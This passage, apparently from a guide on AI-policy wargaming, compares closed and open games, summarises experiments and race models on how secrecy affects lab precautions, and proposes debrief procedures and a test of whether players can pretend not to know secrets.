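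However, the experiment did not test secrecy itself. A team with the hack had an extra weapon, so the slides changed what teams could do as well as what they knew. The teams also had no opponent, and no facilitator ruled on the results. This made the 115 plans easy to compare, but it also meant nobody lied to the players or hid anything from them during play. The experiment shows that a private slide can change a team's plan, but not what would have happened if both sides had seen the slide.

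### Watching a rival cut corners

A much simpler game shows how people react to a rival they can see. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied the race. After five rounds, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round.

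Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how careful players were, although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. The best predictor of a player's choice was what the opponent had just done. In the fullest version of the analysis, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose it next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less consistent.

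If people copy the risks they see a rival take, hiding the rival's choices should change what they do. It might calm them, or they might assume the worst and cut corners anyway. We can't tell which from this experiment, because both players could always see each other's moves. The researchers also looked for the copying effect only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs a fresh test. They could run the game again and hide the opponent's choices from half the pairs.

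### Secret and public build-ups

Intelligence Rising offers a looser comparison, since its teams can build up both military power and cyber power, which is easy to hide. Spying was common in these games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams only sometimes used military force before the endgame, mostly over Taiwan. This might suggest, but does not establish, that secret cyber power destabilises a race more than a visible army does.

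That may be true, but these games are only suggestive. The teams chose what to hide, and they would hide the actions most likely to alarm a rival. Those actions might have caused just as much trouble if taken openly. Cyber power can also do things that an army can't, such as stealing a model without starting a war. The evidence also comes mostly from the recollections of three facilitators.

Organisers could separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the weapon by making teams in half the games announce their cyber programmes but letting them build up their armies in secret. If armies then caused most of the crises in those games, secrecy would be the likelier explanation.

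### What do models of a race predict?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes from a mathematical model that secrecy makes an AI race less dangerous.

In the model, each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's precaution level.

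Suppose two labs dislike each other so much that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. Lab A has a capability of 1.5 and lab B has 1.2, out of a maximum of 2.

If neither lab knows its own capability or the other's, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions slightly would raise the risk of disaster as much as it raised a lab's chance of winning, so neither lab has a reason to do it. Both take full precautions, and there is no disaster.

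If each lab knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its precautions at half that number. Weaker labs take bigger risks because they would probably lose otherwise. Lab A sets its precautions at 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

If both labs know everything, A can see that B could score 1.2 by abandoning all precautions. To make sure B gains nothing by trying, A cuts its own precautions to 0.3, which also gives A a score of 1.2. The chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

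Knowing B's capability has the opposite effect when B is far behind. If B's capability is 0.3, A can take full precautions and still win. When A can't see B's capability, it keeps its precautions at 0.75 in case B is close.

| Capabilities of the two labs | Neither lab knows any | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
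| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Full knowledge is the most dangerous condition on average in this example, but that can change if the labs are less hostile. If each lab values a rival's success half as much as its own, and the maximum capability is 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each lab knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both labs know both capabilities.

The result also depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a lead only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on a number they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20.

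In the main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, and a lab that is far ahead can still see that it is safe to slow down.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose this case and three others to fit their model, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a test.

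Both models let each side choose its precautions only once, but teams in a crisis exercise can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. There is no risk of disaster if both firms develop no faster than safety research allows. Each firm can be tempted to race ahead, but may hold back because its rival would race in return.

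This threat works less well if a firm can hide its new models until it releases them. Suppose safety research advances at half a firm's top speed and new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. When the risk of disaster is moderate, firms may still hold back if racing is detected after a short delay, but not after a long one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside the labs, could shorten the delay.

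Faster detection can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. If the firms trust each other only moderately, this temptation can make a plan to stop at once unworkable, but even faster detection makes the plan workable again.

Hiding what a lab can do may therefore have the opposite effect from hiding what it is doing. A lab that doesn't know a rival is just behind may take more care, but a treaty to pause training may collapse if nobody can check who is still training. A control cell should decide separately whether to hide capabilities and whether to hide activities. It should also treat the models as a source of hypotheses, because they assume that everyone calculates the best response, which few players will manage in a 30-minute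 turn.

### Three complaints about closed games

A player cast as a minister may spend the afternoon planting false stories and learn more about deception than about AI policy. This is a serious problem if secret actions are easy to take, so the rules should limit them. Players also need guidance on realism. Avin and colleagues told their players to pursue their characters' goals within real-world constraints. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality.

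Deception can also lead players to policy questions they might otherwise miss. After falling for the false pause, a government has to ask what proof it should have demanded and who could have supplied it.

A player who loses to an intrusion she never saw may also suspect that the facilitator made it up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a separate group of adjudicators can prevent scepticism about the facilitator, whether or not players voice it. But in a closed game, the players can't see those adjudicators at work either.

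It helps to put the starting secrets in a sealed envelope on the table before play and open it afterwards. The facilitators can then show the dice rolls and point out the clues each team could have found. If there were no clues, the players have good reason to complain, and the organisers should fix the scenario before reusing it.

The third complaint is that closed games are harder to study, because the important arguments happen in several rooms at once, or only in a player's head. Schneider and colleagues addressed this by asking for written reasons. Each team described its plan, chose from a list of 16 actions and ranked its objectives. Each player then filled in a survey alone. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons, a dispute that a team's agreed plan could leave out.

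The written plans also showed which information players had used. Many said that a port was important, and that port appeared only in the players' booklets, not in the spoken briefing. A closed game that collects such plans may leave a better record than an open game in which players talk but don't write anything down.

### The debrief

In the early role-plays that led to Intelligence Rising, the debrief began as soon as play ended. According to Avin and colleagues, the facilitator revealed the hidden facts, and the players judged how well they had met their characters' goals, discussed what had surprised them, and recorded any rulings they disagreed with. Recording these disagreements matters because a surprise may come from a gap in the facilitator's knowledge rather than a player's mistake.

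Before the facilitators reveal anything, each team should write down what it believes and how confident it is, because people who have heard the answer often remember having expected it. The teams can then take turns describing events as they understood them, starting with the team that knew least, since hearing from the lab first would spoil the other teams' accounts.

Next, the facilitators go through the master record turn by turn. At each important decision, they explain what was true, which teams knew it and what the others could have done to find out. They should include secret actions that failed, because a team may have spent two turns worrying about one of them. They can keep events that the control cell prepared but never used secret, especially if the organisers want to run the scenario again.

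The card that states the AI's goals should come last. Once players learn that the AI was trustworthy, a decision to shut it off will look foolish, even if the test results at the time justified it. Players should discuss the decision first, while they still have only the evidence that the lab had.

For the same reason, the facilitators should compare each team's beliefs with its evidence as well as the ground truth. After the false pause, they might ask how likely each team thought it was that the American lab was still training in turn 3, which it was. The estimates below are invented.

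| Team | Its estimate | What its evidence supported | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government | 5% | A low figure, but it had only the lab's word | It should have asked for proof |
| Chinese government | 95% | Perhaps 70%, because customers could also keep a data centre busy | It was right, but too confident |
| Chinese company | 10% | A low figure, because two engineers sincerely said their projects had stopped | It should have asked who else might know |

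If players were scored only on accuracy, the Chinese government would finish far ahead and learn nothing from its score. Its guess was correct, but its overconfidence would have mattered more if it had bombed the data centre based on those electricity records. The Chinese company reasoned well from poor sources, so it needs better sources more than better reasoning.

At the end of the debrief, each team can name one piece of information that would have changed its decision. If three teams name the same one, such as an independent report on the lab's computer use, making that information available is a policy idea worth examining.

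### A test of pretending

An organiser could find out how well players pretend by using a single turn of the false pause. Every team would play the American government and decide how to respond to the lab's announcement. The organiser would randomly give each team one of three versions:

| Version | Reports the team receives | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Only the public report and its own private report | Use everything you have |
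| Open, with pretending | All five reports | Act only on what the American government would know |
| Open, without pretending | All five reports | Use everything you have |

The main measure would be the share of teams that demand proof of the pause. Suppose 20 per cent demand it in the closed version and 90 per cent when they can use every report. If about 20 per cent of the teams that pretend not to know the secret also demand proof, an open game gives much the same decisions as a closed one. If 55 per cent of them do, pretending has removed only half the effect of knowing the secret. The share might even be below 20 per cent, because a conscientious player may avoid a reasonable question for fear of seeming to cheat.

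To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a rate of 20 per cent from one of 55 per cent, the test would need about 29 teams per version, or 87 in all. That is realistic, since Schneider and colleagues recruited 115. The test would also be cheap, because it needs no opponents and the organiser can write all the reports in advance. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* has called for governments and funders to support more experimental wargaming, and they could start with this test.

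A single turn can't show how players respond to a live opponent who keeps lying to them. Testing that would take full games, and 87 would be about twice as many as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years. A smaller series could still reveal large differences, such as treaties nearly always surviving in open games and collapsing in closed ones.

Language models could play thousands of games in place of people, but the results might mislead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models follow more extreme policies than people in a race with the same steps and stopping rule as Fernández Domingos and Han's. A model that always cuts corners will do so whether or not it can see its rival, so the organisers could wrongly conclude that secrecy has no effect. Models would be more useful for checking the reports before people play, for instance by finding a sentence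 in the closed version that reveals the secret.
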